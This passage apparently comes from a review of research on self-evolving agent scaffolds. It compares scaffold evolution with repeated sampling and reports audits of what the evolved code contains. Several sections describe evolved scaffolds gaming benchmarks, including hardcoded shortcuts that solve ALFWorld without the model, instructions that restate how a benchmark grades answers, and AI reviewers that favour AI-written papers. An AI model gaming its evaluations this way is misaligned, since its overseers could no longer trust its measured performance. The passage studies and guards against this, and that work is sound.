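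Edits can also add less in combination than they do separately. Hyperagents made two main changes to mini-SWE-agent for the banking tasks, a better tool interface and new instructions for handling a case. The interface alone raised reliability from 27.4% to 34.4%, and the instructions alone raised it to 32.0%. Together they raised it to only 32.6%, which is 6.3 points below the sum of the two separate gains. With Codex, the shortfall was 6.6 points. The edits may interfere with each other, or they may simply overlap, since a second edit cannot fix a failure that the first has already fixed.

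In other cases, changes worked better together than individually. Hyperagents' two main changes to Codex for the terminal tasks each lowered reliability slightly when tested alone, so a search that tests every edit separately would have rejected both. But the agent with all the changes scored 2.7 points above the seed.

Stricter rules for accepting edits have a similar drawback, since they can reject the best version. Wang and colleagues took four stored versions from each run and applied a rule that requires a higher score and few losses on individual tasks. It kept the best of the four in only six of 16 cases, while the methods' own rules, most of which accept any working version, kept it in 15. The strict rule was applied to results from only two attempts at about 20 tasks, so noise probably caused some of its mistakes.

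### Five attempts or five scaffolds

Evolving a scaffold uses up many attempts at the search tasks. An agent with a fixed scaffold could use the same number of attempts to solve those tasks directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Allen Institute for AI, compared the two approaches in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, and allowed every method five attempts per task. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

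| Method | Without tests (%) | With tests (%) | Solved at least once, with tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the seed | 68.2 | 67.6 | not given |
| Parallel sampling: five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement: each attempt builds on the last | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Evolution: five versions of one shared scaffold | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Scaffold edits for each task separately | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

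Without tests, the model had to judge its own work. In parallel sampling, it picked the best of its five answers and scored about four points higher than with a single attempt. The evolution method was AHE without the component that looks for existing scaffolds elsewhere. The model edited the scaffold based on its own reading of earlier attempts, and the result was slightly worse than the seed scaffold.

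With tests, the gap between evolution and parallel sampling grows to 12 points, but most of it comes from how each method uses the tests. Parallel sampling uses them to pick an answer, so a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes. Evolution uses them to improve and choose a scaffold, which then gets a single attempt at each task. If the seed solves a task half the time, parallel sampling would solve it 97% of the time. A scaffold that raised the chance of success on a single attempt to 70% would be a large improvement, but it would still score lower than parallel sampling.

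The last column is a fairer comparison because it scores every method on its best attempt. On this measure, evolution solved 79.0% of the tasks and parallel sampling solved 82.0%. The five evolving scaffolds therefore did no better than five attempts with the unchanged seed.

A good scaffold should also help on new tasks, where no hidden tests are available to pick an answer. Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used ten other tasks to choose among them, and tested the chosen scaffolds on the remaining 34. The evolved scaffolds averaged 63.2%, the same as the seed scaffold. Doubling the number of rounds to ten did not help Claude Opus 4.6, the only model they tested with more rounds.

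Two runs on 34 tasks could have missed a gain of two or three points. The runs were also short. In *Beneath the Surface*, AHE ran for 20 generations, and its reliability on held-out terminal tasks rose by about eight points with mini-SWE-agent and about three with Codex. These results suggest that evolution may need more than ten rounds, though each comes from one run and only 20 tasks.

*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) also found no clear advantage at equal budgets. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the evolved scaffold solved 65.7% and the original 64.2%, which is not a significant difference.

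### Games where editing paid off

A better scaffold may not help much on Terminal-Bench, since a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested agents on long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. They compared an agent that edited its scaffold as it worked on a game with one that had the same budget and kept refining its play with a fixed scaffold.

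The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Across 25 games, scaffold editing raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2, a relative gain of about 80% for each. On five EdgeBench games, where the agent has 12 hours to write a program that plays well, the average relative gain was 11%.

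In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols. When it could edit only its notes, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compares the symbols pixel by pixel and recognizes rotated or mirrored copies. It then completed all six levels in 256 actions.

The 80% overstates the benefit of such tools. The researchers had switched off note-taking in the fixed scaffold. Restoring it raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 59.3, which is nearly half of the total gain. The agent also edited its scaffold separately for each game, so the gains, like Live-SWE-agent's, do not carry over to the next task.

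Scaffold editing can still get an agent past a plateau. In EdgeBench's theme park game, Claude Opus 4.8 with the fixed scaffold reached 38.4 within two hours and made no further progress in the remaining ten. With scaffold editing, it was slightly behind after two hours but finished at 47.8.

### Shortcuts in the evolved code

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the gain on search tasks into the effect of extra computation, the effect of overfitting to the benchmark, and a remainder that may be real improvement. To measure the first, the researchers give the seed agent as much computation as the evolved agent uses. To measure the second, they have an AI auditor look for code that exploits quirks of the benchmark, then test the evolved agent with that code disabled. Suppose the seed agent scores 40%, or 45% with extra computation, and the evolved agent scores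 70%, or 55% with the code disabled. Of the 30 points gained, 5 come from computation and 15 from overfitting, which leaves 10 that may be real improvement.

In an audit of 21 experiments with statistically significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. At most the remaining third was real improvement, because the audit can miss shortcuts.

Overfitting's share of the gain varied widely by benchmark, from about 89% on ALFWorld and 83% on LiveMath, a set of math problems, to about 5% on SWE-bench Verified. In the most extreme case, the search turned a small model's ALFWorld scaffold into a 503-line program with a table of 47 objects and their likely locations. The program solved every search task without calling the model.

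Real software projects offer fewer shortcuts of this kind, but an audit that finds none doesn't guarantee a better agent. Two SWE-bench agents had no detected shortcuts and still did worse than their seeds on held-out tasks. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports that two published methods, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, scored below the starting scaffold on held-out tasks in half of 24 comparisons, by up to about ten points.

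### Limiting what the search can keep

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) at Google try to prevent overfitting during the search. The agent may still edit any part of its scaffold, but five rules restrict which edits the search tests and keeps:

- **Fewer edits at a time.** In the coding runs, an early version may combine up to four edits, but a version in the final rounds may contain only one. This makes it easier to tell which edit helped.
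- **A check for leaks.** Before any test, a language model reads the changed code and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the search tasks.
- **A margin for noise.** The researchers first retest the seed to see how much its score varies. A new version may not fall below the best score so far by more than that amount.
- **A price for extra computation.** A version that scores higher may use more tokens, in proportion to its gain. In the coding runs, a version that solved seven more of its 178 attempts could use up to 185% more.
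- **Pruning.** If recent edits to a component have brought no measured gain, the search marks that component for removal.

The largest gain on tasks used in the search was 14.1 points, from 64.6% to 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same scaffold gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the search. The largest gain on an outside benchmark was 4.7 points. It came on JobBench, a set of professional tasks, after a search on legal work with Claude Opus 4.8.

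In that legal search, the researchers compared RRSI with four earlier methods. The last column averages three outside benchmarks of office and professional work:

| Method | Search tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
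| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained the least on the search tasks and the most on the outside benchmarks. This difference did not appear on the held-out legal tasks, where all five methods scored about the same. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark can detect memorized answers, but they cannot detect edits that suit only the benchmark's format and grading, because they share both.

The scaffolds contain edits of this kind. Meta-Harness added 730 words of instructions that largely restate how the legal benchmark grades answers. TTHE added about 8,500 words, roughly 1,000 of which apply only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI accepted only four edits in 20 rounds. These edits have the agent recheck its work before finishing and look for specific gaps in the files it has written.

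A second run of RRSI averaged 43.7 on the outside benchmarks, so the result does not depend on one lucky search. But the evolved agent used 55% more tokens per attempt than the seed agent. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation, because the two were not compared using the same number of tokens.

RRSI did less well in a test by another team. In *TransHarness*, Xia and colleagues evolved mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro tasks and tested it on DeepSWE, where the seed solved 73.2% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash:

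| Method | Gained from fixed failures (points) | Lost from broken successes (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

The four methods fixed similar numbers of failures and differed mainly in how much working behavior they broke. TransHarness, the team's own method, adds advice that appears only in particular situations, such as when the agent is about to submit its work. This may be why it broke less. Its lead over RRSI is about ten of 339 attempts, so it needs confirmation.

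### When the test stops distinguishing agents

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who developed the Red Queen Gödel Machine, argue in a July 2026 post that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. When they kept the evaluation fixed in a long search, progress stalled because all the strong candidates scored about the same. Such a plateau is not evidence that the base model has reached its limit, since the model might still support better agents that would not score higher on the test.

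Their system therefore improves the evaluators too. When the task is writing research papers, the evaluators are AI reviewers. At set points in the run, a new reviewer can replace the current one if it is more accurate on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then deletes the old reviewer's scores so they no longer influence the search.

With about the same amount of search, this raised the average rate at which a panel of four AI reviewers accepted the agent's papers from 21.8% to 38.8%. But acceptance by AI reviewers is weak evidence of quality. Iacob and colleagues found that such reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, and they had to train a stricter reviewer to correct this. The known examples prevent the standard from drifting, but they limit it to the qualities those examples can measure.
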